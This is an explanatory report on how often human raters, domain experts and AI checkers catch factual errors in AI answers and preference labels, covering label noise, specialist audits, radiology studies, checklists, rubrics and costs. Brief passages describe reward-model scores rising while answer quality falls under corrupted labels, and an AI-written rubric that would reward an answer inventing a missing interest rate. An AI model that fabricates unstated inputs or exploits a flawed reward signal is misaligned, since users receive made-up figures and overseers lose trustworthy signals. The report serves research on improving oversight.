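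The usual check on a reward model, how often it picks the preferred answer in a pair, may not reveal any of this. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately corrupted preference labels and found that the reward signal halved once between a sixth and a third of them were corrupt, yet the result of this check barely changed. With half the labels corrupted, using the reward model to choose among several answers worked no better than choosing at random, while the scores it gave the chosen answers kept rising.

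In the worked example, 35.5% of the labels favour the wrong answer, slightly more than the upper end of Wu's range. But this rate applies only to pairs whose sole difference is an error in one answer. In a real training set, most pairs differ in other ways, and raters judge many of those differences well.

### What re-checks of published labels found

Several research teams have re-examined published datasets in which people had marked texts as factually right or wrong. Their results help check the estimate that 7.7% of approved answers are wrong.

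Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) provide the closest comparison in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. They took 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent with the source text, had an AI model suggest possible errors, and checked the suggestions themselves. They confirmed errors in 128 summaries (26%), or 31% after excluding 88 they could not decide on.

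That is three to four times the estimate, but the original annotators were not necessarily careless. Their sample also contained 1,150 summaries that they had labelled inconsistent. If all of those labels were right, they had caught 1,150 of 1,278 faulty summaries, or 90%. Missing the other 10% left errors in a quarter of the approved summaries because so many of the summaries in the sample were faulty. These figures count a summary as caught if the annotator found any error in it. Peisakhovsky and colleagues raised the count of individual errors from 1,627 to 2,131, so the annotators had missed nearly a quarter of the errors now known.

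Other re-checks counted both missed errors and false alarms. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* found that between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong across four datasets. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 sets, found 6.7% mislabelled, and judged another 9.1% too ambiguous to have a right label. In the worked example, 71 missed errors and 45 false alarms make 11.6% of the labels wrong, which is within the range of these results.

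The agreement is partly luck, because these datasets differ from the example in prevalence and in how people labelled them. Seo and colleagues chose equal numbers of supported and unsupported statements. In most of the labels they corrected, someone had marked a supported statement as unsupported, so false alarms were more common than missed errors.

All of these figures are probably too low because the researchers used AI models to choose which labels to re-examine. An error that both the original annotators and the models missed would go uncounted. Seo and colleagues inspected only 344 of their 1,749 examples by hand.

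Cecil and Freedman re-checked a medical dataset in the same way. Of 65 sections that the annotators had passed but GPT-5 had flagged, medical experts found errors in 51, or 78%. The experts used a broader definition of an error than the original annotators, and some of what they found was trivial, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis. But one section was wrong about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure, an error that could harm someone.

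Wrong labels can also make a good error detector look useless. When Cecil and Freedman used only the sections on which all the first annotators agreed as their answer key, just six sections counted as faulty, and about 2% of GPT-5's flags appeared to be right. After the experts ruled on the disputed sections, 90% of the flags appeared to be right. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, correcting the labels moved one model from second place to eighth out of nine.

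### Reliability at other detection rates

The false alarm rate is 5% in every row, and the prevalence is 10% in every row except the second. The rows for three raters assume that the raters make mistakes independently and that all errors are equally hard to detect, so they are best cases.

| | 30% detection | 60% detection | 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved answers that are wrong | 7.6% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
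| The same, if prevalence is 30% | 24% | 15% | 4.3% |
| Flagged answers that are really wrong | 40% | 57% | 67% |
| Errors caught by a majority of three | 22% | 65% | 97% |
| Errors caught if any one of three flags | 66% | 94% | 99.9% |
| Correct answer wins a comparison | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| Score difference (Bradley–Terry) | 0.62 | 1.39 | 2.94 |

For AI raters, prevalence is the least certain input, and it matters most for approved answers. Raising the detection rate from 20% to 40% lowers the share of approved answers that are wrong only from 8.6% to 6.6%, while raising prevalence from 5% to 20% increases that share from 3.8% to 16%. Prevalence also changes with the topic and with every new AI model, so an old figure may be badly out of date.

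The extent to which raters miss the same errors is almost as uncertain, because few studies report which raters caught which errors. This overlap doesn't affect the estimates for a single rater, but it determines whether hiring more raters is worth the money. The false alarm rate is easier to measure, by including test items that have no errors, and it matters mainly for flagged answers and for the any-flag rule. The least tested assumption about comparisons is that raters who miss an error choose at random, when they will usually have some other reason to prefer one answer.

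A developer who mainly wants to know how many approved answers are wrong can skip most of these inputs and have experts check a random sample of approved answers. If they find errors in 15 out of 200, the estimate is 7.5%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. This estimate is a minimum, because the experts will miss some errors too.

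## Whether experts catch more

Experts catch more errors than non-experts in subjects they know closely, but they still miss many. In the best test so far, PhD-level specialists checked AI-written research reports in their own fields and accepted more than a quarter, and probably over 40%, of the false claims that researchers had planted. Their advantage seems to shrink when the subject is even slightly removed from their own work.

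### Specialists checking claims in their own fields

Huang and colleagues tried to give their specialists reports they were qualified to check. They recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and education. Each student proposed six research questions on subjects where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. AI research tools wrote reports on the questions, and the student picked the three they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, so there were probably only five specialists.

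They judged about 40 sentences per report, with preference given to claims that were central to the report or that an AI checker had doubted. The hidden test items included 120 doctored claims and 23 true ones. One doctored claim swapped the findings of two papers, and another changed "one per 1,000" bacterial cells to "one in every 300".

The specialists were right about 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims, or 87 of them. This score mixes doctored and true claims, so it is not a detection rate, but it does set limits on one. If the specialists accepted all 23 true claims, the other 64 right answers were doctored claims they caught:

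(87 − 23) / 120 = 53%.

If they wrongly rejected all 23 true claims, all 87 right answers were doctored claims:

87 / 120 = 72.5%.

The real rate is probably near the bottom of this range. The true claims were narrow and their citations supported them, so the specialists had little reason to reject many. Even if they had wrongly rejected 20% of the true claims, they would have caught only 57% of the false ones.

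When the specialists reviewed the hidden claims afterwards, they confirmed the intended verdict on 99.3% of them (all but one), so faulty test items do not explain the misses. The specialists could recognise the errors once someone pointed them out. They had also been highly confident in their original labels, so a specialist's confidence is a poor guide to whether a label is right.

The specialists' detection rate was about twice that of journal reviewers, who found about 30% of major flaws, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. The specialists had to judge each sentence, while the reviewers had to find the errors in a whole manuscript. No non-experts took the specialists' test, so it measures how much specialists miss but not how much their expertise adds.

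### Judging evidence instead of finding it

The specialists did much better when they had evidence from an AI checker to judge. In three further rounds, each with a stronger checker than the last, the checker searched the literature and gave a verdict on each claim. Where the verdict differed from the existing label, the specialist compared the checker's evidence with the reasons for the label and decided whether to change the label. The specialists did not know how accurate the checker was, and the researchers warned them that both the checker's verdicts and their own labels contained mistakes.

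| Round | Accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing a specialist's work | Share of specialists' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The audits took about a third of the total time. Specialists spent a little over half as long on a disputed claim in the first audit as on a claim in the unaided round, and less than a third as long in the later audits. Huang and colleagues also calculated that accuracy would still have reached 85.3% if specialists had audited only a random half of the disputes in each round.

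Their breakdown of who corrected or misled whom matches the results of the first audit. The percentages correspond to these numbers of hidden claims:

| Specialist before the audit | AI checker | Specialist after the audit | Hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 (44.8%) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 (22.4%) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 (13.3%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 (11.2%) |
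| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 (5.6%) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 (2.8%) |

The specialists were right about 87 of the 143 claims unaided and 115 with the checker, which was right about 104 (73%) on its own. They accepted 32 of the 40 corrections they should have accepted and were misled by four of the 23 they should have rejected. So they were fairly good at telling strong evidence from weak, even on claims they had first got wrong.

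The weak point is the 16 claims that both got wrong, which can stay wrong until a better checker challenges them.

The specialists may not account for the whole rise to 90.9%. No comparison group rechecked its labels without the AI, so part of the gain could come from taking a second look. By the last round, a much stronger checker was supplying the evidence, and the specialists may have added less to its verdicts than they did in the first audit.

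Existing expert labels may have similar problems. Huang and colleagues ran their checker on 200 labels from ExpertQA, a set of AI answers to questions written by experts, and it disagreed with 90. They set aside 14 sentences that made no factual claim and gave 30 of the remaining 76 to new experts, who saw neither the old label nor the checker's result. The new experts agreed with the checker on 28. If that proportion held for all 76, about 71 of the 200 labels, or 35%, would be wrong. But the new experts could use AI tools, which may make the same mistakes as the checker. The figure also does not apply to ExpertQA as a whole, because the sample contained equal numbers of "definitely correct" and "definitely incorrect" labels.

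### How far outsiders fall behind

The best-known comparison of specialists and outsiders is GPQA, a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues released in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed. It also reports that highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question.

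Each question had four options, so guessing alone would give 25%. If everyone who did not know the answer guessed at random, the outsiders knew

(0.34 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 12%

of the answers, and the specialists 53%. So half an hour with a search engine did very little to make up for missing knowledge.

The gap between experts and non-experts would be smaller on ordinary AI answers, because GPQA uses questions chosen so that a web search would not settle them. Rating is also easier than answering in one respect, since the answer names specific facts to look up. But a rater who could not answer a question after half an hour of searching is unlikely to notice a subtle mistake in an answer to it.

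The gap also depends on the type of error. In *DeepStress* (2026), three annotators checked 50 AI-written documents, some with deliberate factual errors. Their feedback suggested that prior knowledge of the topic made some errors easy to recognise, while others would seem plausible to non-specialists. It makes sense to pay for expertise to catch these plausible errors.

### Junior and senior radiologists

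Experience can help people catch more errors even when they all know the subject. For *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), Gertz, Dratsch and colleagues planted 150 errors, including omissions, misspellings and confusions of left and right, in 100 reports and mixed them with 100 error-free ones. Two senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors on average. Two attending physicians, who had finished their training, averaged 80.0%, the same as two residents, who were still in training. The best reader, one of the seniors, caught 94.7%.

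The residents detected errors at the same rate as the attending physicians but took longer, a difference that measuring detection alone would not have shown. *Can GPT-4 Improve Accuracy in Radiology Reports?* (Hall, 2024) reports that residents spent an average of 67 seconds per report, compared with 43 for attending physicians and 51 for seniors.

These rates are much higher than those of journal reviewers, but the task was closer to proofreading. The readers were looking only for errors, and no report had more than three, according to RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024). Gertz and colleagues acknowledged that readers may have tried harder because they knew researchers were observing them.

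Experience mattered more in a later test. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, had 12 Chinese radiologists read 100 emergency reports containing 64 planted errors. The reported detection rates were 51.6% and 53.1% for residents and 68.8% to 93.8% for attending and senior radiologists. Residents caught only 25% and 50% of critical omissions, such as a problem described in the findings but missing from the conclusion.

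Radiologists also miss errors that occur naturally in reports. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2026), three radiologists with three, six and ten years' experience searched 300 real reports that contained 335 confirmed errors. They found and correctly classified between 45% and 67% of the errors, taking about a minute per report. A radiologist who noticed an error but put it in the wrong one of five categories got no credit, so their detection rates were probably somewhat higher.

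### How closely the expert has to match the subject

Huang and colleagues found in a pilot that expertise can be very narrow. They asked specialists in training language models by reinforcement learning to check reports on systems that retrieve documents before answering, and vice versa. Both topics belong to language model research, yet the annotators often worked more slowly and made more mistakes. People who had moved on to a new topic also had trouble with recent work on their old one. Professors had broader knowledge than current PhD students but were often less familiar with fine details.

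These observations come from a pilot and don't include detection rates. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. They asked annotators with postgraduate degrees to compare AI-written reports on computer science questions. In the "near-expert" condition, four annotators chose existing questions within or near their area. In the "deep-expert" condition, five annotators wrote their own questions on topics they knew intimately, often from their own research.

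The study had no planted errors, so it measured how often the annotators agreed with an AI judge, not how often they were right. Near-experts agreed with the judge's overall ranking on 65.0% of 60 pairs, and deep experts on 57.3% of 75 pairs. With so few pairs, this difference could easily be due to chance. The two conditions also used different questions and slightly different sets of AI systems.

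In a follow-up, Hwang and colleagues showed annotators 151 passages where they and the AI judge had disagreed about relevance, along with the judge's reasons where available. In both conditions, annotators kept their own judgment about 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts adopted the AI's answer more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. This contrast was statistically significant (p = 0.004) but came from very few people.

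This could mean that near-experts were learning from a better-informed judge, or that they could not tell when it was wrong. Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their pilot, where a second human annotator with a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first. This raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Adding a second expert from a neighbouring field may therefore improve accuracy less than the higher agreement suggests.

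### When experts disagree about what is false

Experts can also disagree because a claim is hard to classify. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had specialists with fact-checking experience judge claims from AI answers about politics and current events. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Alpha was 0.47 on the claims used to develop the method and 0.39 on a separate test set of about 300. By contrast, alpha was 0.83 when experts classified the type of source an answer cited.

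If each expert called 20% of claims false, an alpha of 0.39 would mean that two experts agreed on about 80% of claims overall. But when one called a claim false, the other would agree only about half the time.

Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires. Wilde and colleagues had senior experts settle such cases. Many of them could be settled with less effort by a clearer rule, such as one specifying whether a claim about "most states" needs a count.

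The experts also seem to have missed some real errors. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. In 60% of them, the AI was right or had found a problem. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The 60% includes ambiguous cases as well as plain errors, so it is not the rate at which the experts missed errors.

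*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports even weaker agreement among experts who reviewed answers from an Icelandic AI information service. They agreed 74% of the time on whether an answer was free of hallucinations, but kappa was negative, meaning they agreed slightly less than chance would predict. Only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, so this result is very uncertain.

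Experts agree much more when an error is visible in the text itself. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' radiology study, two senior radiologists independently judged whether reports contained errors of this kind, such as a fracture described in the findings and denied in the conclusion. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.78 at one hospital and 0.85 at another. A buyer who sees low agreement among experts should therefore find out whether the errors are hard to notice or the standard is unclear, because hiring better experts will not fix an unclear standard.

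### What experts cost, and when they are worth it

The hourly rate for experts can be surprisingly low. Huang and colleagues paid about $30 an hour and Hwang and colleagues $31, roughly twice the $15 median that American data workers reported in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey. Lawyers and doctors can cost far more. But difficult claims are expensive to check mainly because checking them takes a long time.

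Experts spent over 400 hours on Huang and colleagues' full set of 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds. If the unaided round took 65.5% of that time, as it did in the test set, a single check took about 17 minutes and cost about $8. Hwang and colleagues' annotators needed 45 to 50 minutes to rank three whole reports, at a cost of about $25, and 90 minutes if they also judged relevance, coverage and citations separately.

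In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If each answer contains one difficult claim, a well-matched specialist with a 55% detection rate and the same false alarm rate would catch 55 errors instead of 29, and the share of approved answers that are wrong would fall from 7.7% to 5.0%. At about $8 per claim, the specialist's work would cost around $8,300, or about $320 for each of the 26 extra errors caught.

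At 30% prevalence, the cost per extra error would fall to about $110. At the $400 an hour that AI labs pay some lawyers, it would be more than $4,000 at 10% prevalence. These figures are rough, because the example's rates are illustrative and most claims take much less than 17 minutes to check. But they suggest using specialists on topics where errors are common, non-experts rarely notice them, and a missed error could do serious harm. Spending $320 to catch a wrong drug dose may be justified, but spending that much to catch the wrong year for a heart transplant probably is not.

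For a large preference set, the supply of experts is a harder limit than the money to pay them. Both teams matched experts closely to questions by letting them write their own. That works for testing a model, but users ask about too many topics for a developer to find someone who has published on each one. For users' questions, it is more practical to have broadly qualified people judge most answers and to use close specialists only for a sample of them and for disputes.

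### How a poor match shows up in hidden test items

Hidden test items can reveal whether a rater knows the subject of a particular answer. They should include errors that a careful reader could catch from the text alone, errors that require knowledge of the subject, and true claims. A heart surgeon checking answers about the history of transplants might produce results like those of the poorly matched rater in this invented example:

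| | Well-matched rater | Poorly matched rater |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions within the text caught | 80% | 80% |
| Errors requiring subject knowledge caught | 60% | 25% |
| True claims wrongly rejected | 5% | 5% |

Both raters are equally careful, so they would score equally on a test made up mainly of contradictions. They differ only on errors that require knowledge to detect. If both detection rates for planted errors were low, carelessness or lack of time would be a likelier explanation than lack of knowledge. A rater who rejects whatever they do not recognise can be identified because they also reject true claims.

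The test needs enough items to distinguish these raters. With 20 knowledge errors and a pass mark of nine, a rater who catches 60% of errors would fail about 6% of the time, and one who catches 25% would pass about 4% of the time. With ten errors and a pass mark of five, those figures rise to 17% and 8%. Preparing 20 items per subject is a lot of work, but Huang and colleagues used about that many doctored claims per specialist.

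The developer can also test how readily raters defer. On some hidden items, it can show raters a wrong verdict with plausible reasons after they have given their own, and count how often they abandon a correct answer. Huang and colleagues' specialists abandoned correct answers in four of 23 cases (17%) in the first audit. A much higher share would suggest that a rater does not know the subject well enough to judge the evidence. The developer should tell raters in advance that some verdicts they see will be wrong, as Huang and colleagues did.

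Results should be kept separately for each subject, since an average across subjects could hide one that a rater knows badly. They also go out of date as the field or the rater moves on, so a specialist who passed a year ago may need new test items on recent work.

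## Training, checklists and rubrics

Telling ordinary raters where to look probably helps them catch more errors, as long as the checklist covers the right kinds of error and raters have to answer a question about each one. This is useful because specialists are scarce. Giving raters a list without requiring answers helps much less, and checklists can also increase false alarms.

### Beginners with a checklist

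The best evidence comes from COBPeer, an online tool that guides a reviewer through nine parts of a report on a randomised trial. Eight come from the CONSORT checklist, such as how the researchers generated the random sequence and what harms patients suffered. For the ninth, the reviewer compares the main outcome in the manuscript with the one in the trial's public registration, because researchers sometimes switch to an outcome that gave better results.

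For *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) recruited 119 early-career researchers, mostly physicians, who had never reviewed a trial. Each completed an online training module with practice extracts and feedback, then used the COBPeer tool to check one manuscript, with a suggested limit of 30 minutes. The tool split each CONSORT item into specific points, and the user marked whether the manuscript covered each one, with the whole item counted as incomplete if any point was missing.

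Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers provided the correct answers. Chauvin and colleagues compared the beginners with the journals' own reviewers, who had already reported on the same manuscripts. Each manuscript had an average of 2.5 journal reviewers, and a problem counted as caught if any of them had raised it.

The beginners classified 6.39 of the nine parts correctly, compared with 5.03 for usual peer review (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.88 to 1.84).

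| | Beginners with COBPeer | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting: sensitivity | 86% | 20% |
| Incomplete reporting: specificity | 61% | 77% |
| Switched main outcome: sensitivity | 61% | 11% |
| Switched main outcome: specificity | 77% | 98% |

Sensitivity is the detection rate. Specificity is the share of adequate items that a reader correctly passes, and the false alarm rate is the share wrongly flagged. For incomplete reporting, the false alarm rate was 39% for the beginners and 23% for usual peer review.

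The beginners flagged more items than the journals' reviewers did, and a larger share of their flags were correct. Of the 1,071 items in the study, 421 (39%) were inadequate. The beginners flagged 593 items, of which 352 (59%) were inadequate. The journals' reviewers flagged 211, of which 80 (38%) were inadequate, which is no better than picking items at random. Someone who flagged nothing would have classified 5.46 items per manuscript correctly, more than usual peer review did.

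Usual peer review is a weak baseline here because nobody had specifically asked the journals' reviewers to check these items, and they had the rest of the paper to judge. Chauvin and colleagues did not test beginners without the tool or experienced reviewers with it, so the gain could come from the questions, the training or having only one job to do.

The results also varied a lot between items:

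| CONSORT item | Correct answers in training | Inadequate reports caught | Adequate reports wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 100% | 89% | 5% |
| Generating the random sequence | 92% | 76% | 15% |
| Hiding upcoming assignments | 78% | 82% | 28% |
| Results for the outcomes | 64% | 94% | 44% |
| Blinding | 45% | 57% | 24% |
| Harms | 41% | 97% | 92% |
| Definition of the outcomes | 35% | 95% | 57% |
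| Flow of patients through the trial | 32% | 92% | 79% |

The 97% detection rate for harms is almost meaningless because the beginners flagged 113 of the 119 manuscripts. For trial registration, which is a simple question with a clear answer, they caught nearly as many problems and raised hardly any false alarms.

The beginners later did best on the four items with the highest training scores, counting both detection and false alarms. A short practice test can therefore show which items need rewriting before anyone relies on the answers.

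Some of the false alarms probably occurred because COBPeer required every point, while the systematic reviewers called an item inadequate only if the gap would be a real barrier to their work. A checklist for raters needs to state how serious a problem must be before it counts.

### Sending a guideline is not enough

The medical journal *Medicina Clínica* ran three randomised trials of ways to improve its reviews. The trials measured how much manuscripts improved, not how many errors reviewers caught. The first, with only 43 manuscripts, found a promising but inconclusive benefit from adding a statistical reviewer.

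*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) analysed 115 manuscripts, each sent to two clinical reviewers. About half also went to a statistician. In a separate random split, about half went out with a letter that enclosed a reporting guideline and suggested others, such as CONSORT. Two evaluators who did not know which group each manuscript was in scored its first and final versions from 1 to 5 on each of 36 features.

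The statistician added 5.5 points to the improvement, equivalent to one point on five or six of the 36 features. The guideline added 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The paper's 95% confidence intervals, 4.3 to 6.7 for the statistician and −0.3 to 2.1 for the guideline, look too narrow. Its standard deviation of 6.4 points implies a margin of about ±2.3, which would make the intervals 3.2 to 7.8 and −1.4 to 3.2. The statistician clearly helped, and the guideline may have helped a little.

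The journal never asked reviewers whether they had used the guideline, so the trial tested the effect of sending it rather than using it. The statistician was also an extra reviewer, and any third reader might have helped somewhat. A later meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled the first two trials and found a moderate benefit from adding a statistician (0.58 standard deviations, based on 105 manuscripts).

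The third trial, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues' *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (2011), combined the two ideas. A senior statistician checked each paper against the relevant guideline and asked authors for whatever was missing. Each review produced an average of 13.5 requests and took about 70 minutes, including reading time. Of the 51 papers assigned to this extra review, 43% improved in overall quality, compared with 20% of the other 41.

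The main result was less impressive, an average gain of 0.25 on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.54). Authors followed the guideline requests less closely than they followed requests from ordinary reviewers, so the statistician probably found more than the final papers show. One person wrote all the extra reviews, and someone less persistent might have achieved less.

### Reminders help a little

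*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials in which reviewers received an email describing ten important guideline items that authors often report badly. The email asked reviewers to check each item and request anything missing. One trial covered papers reporting the results of randomised trials, and the other covered protocols, the plans that researchers publish beforehand.

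The reminder hardly improved the published articles. In the results papers, authors adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items when reviewers had received the reminder and 66.6% when they had not. The figures for protocols were 46.1% and 45.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The reminder did change what reviewers wrote. Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, read the reviews of 533 of these manuscripts. On average, reviewers who received the reminder asked about 9.0% of the ten items, compared with 5.6% for those who didn't. Counting an item if any of a manuscript's reviewers asked about it, the figures were 21.1% and 13.1%.

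In the published papers, authors had adequately fixed only about 55% of the items that reviewers queried, which helps explain why the articles improved so little. AI raters don't face this problem, because their labels count without an author having to act on them.

Even so, reminded reviewers still missed most of the gaps. Published protocols in the reminder group still had 53.9% of the items inadequately reported. If the submitted versions were no better, a reminded reviewer, who queried 10.1% of the items in protocols, caught at most

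0.101 / 0.539 = 19%

of the inadequate ones. That is far below the 86% for COBPeer, although the two studies used different items and standards. A likely reason is that COBPeer's users had to answer every question, while a busy reviewer could ignore the email.

Reminders can also produce false reassurance. In the reminder group, 14.3% of manuscripts had at least one reviewer who declared all the items adequately reported, compared with 4.5% in the control group. Many items were still inadequately reported in the published articles, so some of those declarations were probably wrong.

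Speich and colleagues recommend that journals hire expert checkers instead. They call the improvement from such checks strong, citing the third *Medicina Clínica* trial and a BMJ Open trial by Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*. That seems overstated, since the main result at *Medicina Clínica* was inconclusive and the BMJ Open trial had only 24 manuscripts.

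### Mentoring

General teaching has not done much better. Training at the BMJ raised error detection only modestly, and a pilot trial of mentoring found no measurable improvement in reviews. That trial, *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* (Wong, Strowd and colleagues, 2017), gave 78 neurology residents five manuscripts, each with ten planted errors, to review over about a year. Half the residents were supposed to discuss each of their first four reviews with a mentor.

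Mentored residents' reviews of the last manuscript averaged 3.25 out of 5 for quality and the other residents' reviews averaged 3.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scores on a test of statistics and research methods fell in both groups. Yet mentored residents rated the programme higher for improving their understanding of research methods (3.69 out of 5, compared with 2.61). Raters' opinion of a training course is therefore a poor measure of whether it worked.

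The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 44 residents reviewed the last manuscript, and those who answered a question about mentoring had attended an average of 2.8 meetings. The paper also does not report how many planted errors the residents caught, which would have been the most direct test.

### Which errors a checklist can find

A reader without a checklist has to think of everything that might be wrong. Omissions are especially hard to find this way because nothing on the page draws attention to them. With a checklist, anyone who understands a question such as "Does the report say how the researchers generated the random sequence?" can answer it by looking. Checklists also help readers find known types of false statement. If Cole and colleagues had told their readers to check every percentage against the size of the group, many more would probably have noticed that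 18.1% of 200 patients is impossible.

A list does little for a false claim that nobody thought to include. If c is the share of errors that the list covers, then

overall detection rate = c × (rate for listed errors) + (1 − c) × (rate for unlisted errors).

Suppose raters catch 29% of all errors without a checklist, and a checklist raises this to 80% for the errors it covers. Raters would then catch 65% of all errors if the checklist covers 70% of them, but only 39% if it covers 20%.

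The result could be worse if the list makes raters look less carefully for other errors. If their detection rate for unlisted errors fell to 10%, a list covering 20% of errors would leave them with an overall rate of 24%, lower than with no list. Chauvin and colleagues did not measure what COBPeer's users noticed outside the nine parts, so their study cannot show whether this happens. To reduce the risk, a form can end with an open question about other errors, and planted-error tests should include errors that are not on the list.

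### Rating an answer claim by claim

Raters told to penalize factual errors have to decide for themselves which statements to check. A developer can instead split the answer into separate claims and require raters to give a source for their verdict on each. This covers false statements that no general checklist could anticipate.

For the answer about the first heart transplant, a completed form might look like this:

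| Question | What the rater found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Did Christiaan Barnard perform the operation? | A hospital history names Barnard | Supported |
| Did it take place in Cape Town? | The same history names a Cape Town hospital | Supported |
| Did it take place in December 1968? | The history gives 3 December 1967 | Contradicted |
| Was Louis Washkansky the patient? | An obituary names Washkansky | Supported |
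| Did Washkansky live another eighteen days? | The obituary gives 21 December 1967 as the date of death | Supported |
| Does the answer say what became of the patient? | It says how long Washkansky lived | Yes |

The rater can now check the year without first suspecting that it is wrong. The last question comes from the user's request because splitting an answer into claims cannot show what the answer leaves out.

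Each question should ask about only one fact. If the form asked whether Barnard operated in Cape Town in December 1968, a rater who found a source for the surgeon and the city might tick the box without checking the year. Raters should also copy out the passage they relied on, and the form should list "no source found" and "contradicted" as separate verdicts.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* applied a similar rule to rubrics. Annotators could mark a criterion as satisfied only if the AI system's work contained enough evidence for it. Two groups labelled everything separately and agreed on 90.4% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.81. That agreement is high for difficult material, but it does not show how often both groups were wrong, and the labelling took about 500 hours of skilled work.

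False alarms build up when raters check many claims. If a rater wrongly rejects 5% of correct claims, the chance of at least one false alarm in an answer with eleven correct claims is

1 − 0.95¹¹ = 43%.

Having a second person check only the claims marked "contradicted" would remove many of these at little cost.

Time is a bigger obstacle, because a rater with three minutes per answer would have about 16 seconds for each of eleven claims, too little to find and read a source. A developer who cannot pay for more time could have raters check only the claims that matter most to the user, plus a few of the others chosen at random. Even checking every claim can miss an answer that misleads as a whole although each claim is true, so the open question at the end is still necessary.

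### Whether rubrics make human raters more accurate

The most direct recent evidence suggests that raters' accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the rubric. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two experienced annotators chose the better answer in 100 pairs. They matched the established preference 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61% with rubrics written by Google's Gemini, when guessing would give 50%.

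Zhang and colleagues had made these pairs hard by selecting for features such as a worse answer that was longer, better formatted or more confident. The rubric writers worked only from the user's request, so they could not tailor the criteria to the answers. Two writers independently drafted each rubric, and a senior reviewer merged their drafts into a short list of yes-or-no questions.

One request in the set asks what the savings will be, given an amount of 120,000 and a period of 30 years but no interest rate. The human rubric checked whether the answer pointed out the missing rate and avoided guessing it. The AI-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so a rater who followed it would have rewarded an answer that made up a rate of 3% and calculated correctly from there.

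No one in the experiment worked without a rubric, so it cannot show how much a good rubric helps or whether a bad one is worse than none. Both annotators used both kinds of rubric on the same pairs and may have remembered some of the pairs. The answer key came from earlier human preferences, which could themselves rest on factual mistakes.

Tests on AI judges do include a condition without a rubric. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, human-written rubrics raised the accuracy of seven models by 25 to 46 percentage points. However, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites a test in which carelessly generated rubrics reduced an AI judge's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%. People may be less easily misled by bad rubrics, since they can see when a criterion makes no sense, but the 61% result suggests that this protects them only partly.

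Higher agreement between raters is not enough to show that a rubric works. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the wording of rubrics made AI judges agree more with each other, but not with people. Clearer wording could likewise make human raters agree more with each other without making them more accurate.

The best evidence that lists of errors help human raters is still indirect. It includes experts who rarely caught false citation details until they had a list, and crowd workers whose scores tracked errors more closely after they had checked for them. Neither result comes from a randomized comparison of how many known errors people catch with and without a list.

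A developer can run that experiment on its own raters by giving half of them the usual instructions and half the claim-by-claim form. Some answers would contain planted errors and others would have none. With 30 raters in each group and ten errors per rater, the margin of error on the difference in detection rates would be about ±10 percentage points. That is enough to detect a gain of 20 points, and a much smaller gain might not justify the extra time the form takes.

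## How many planted errors AI reviewers catch on their own

No checklist can list every false claim in advance, so a developer might have an AI model search each answer for errors and show the rater what it finds. Researchers have measured how many errors AI reviewers catch by planting errors in scientific papers, as they did for human reviewers. The best systems tested in 2026 caught roughly 60% to 80% of the errors, while others caught less than a third. The systems did worst with missing information and with claims that a reader can only check against another source.

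### A hundred errors in psychology papers

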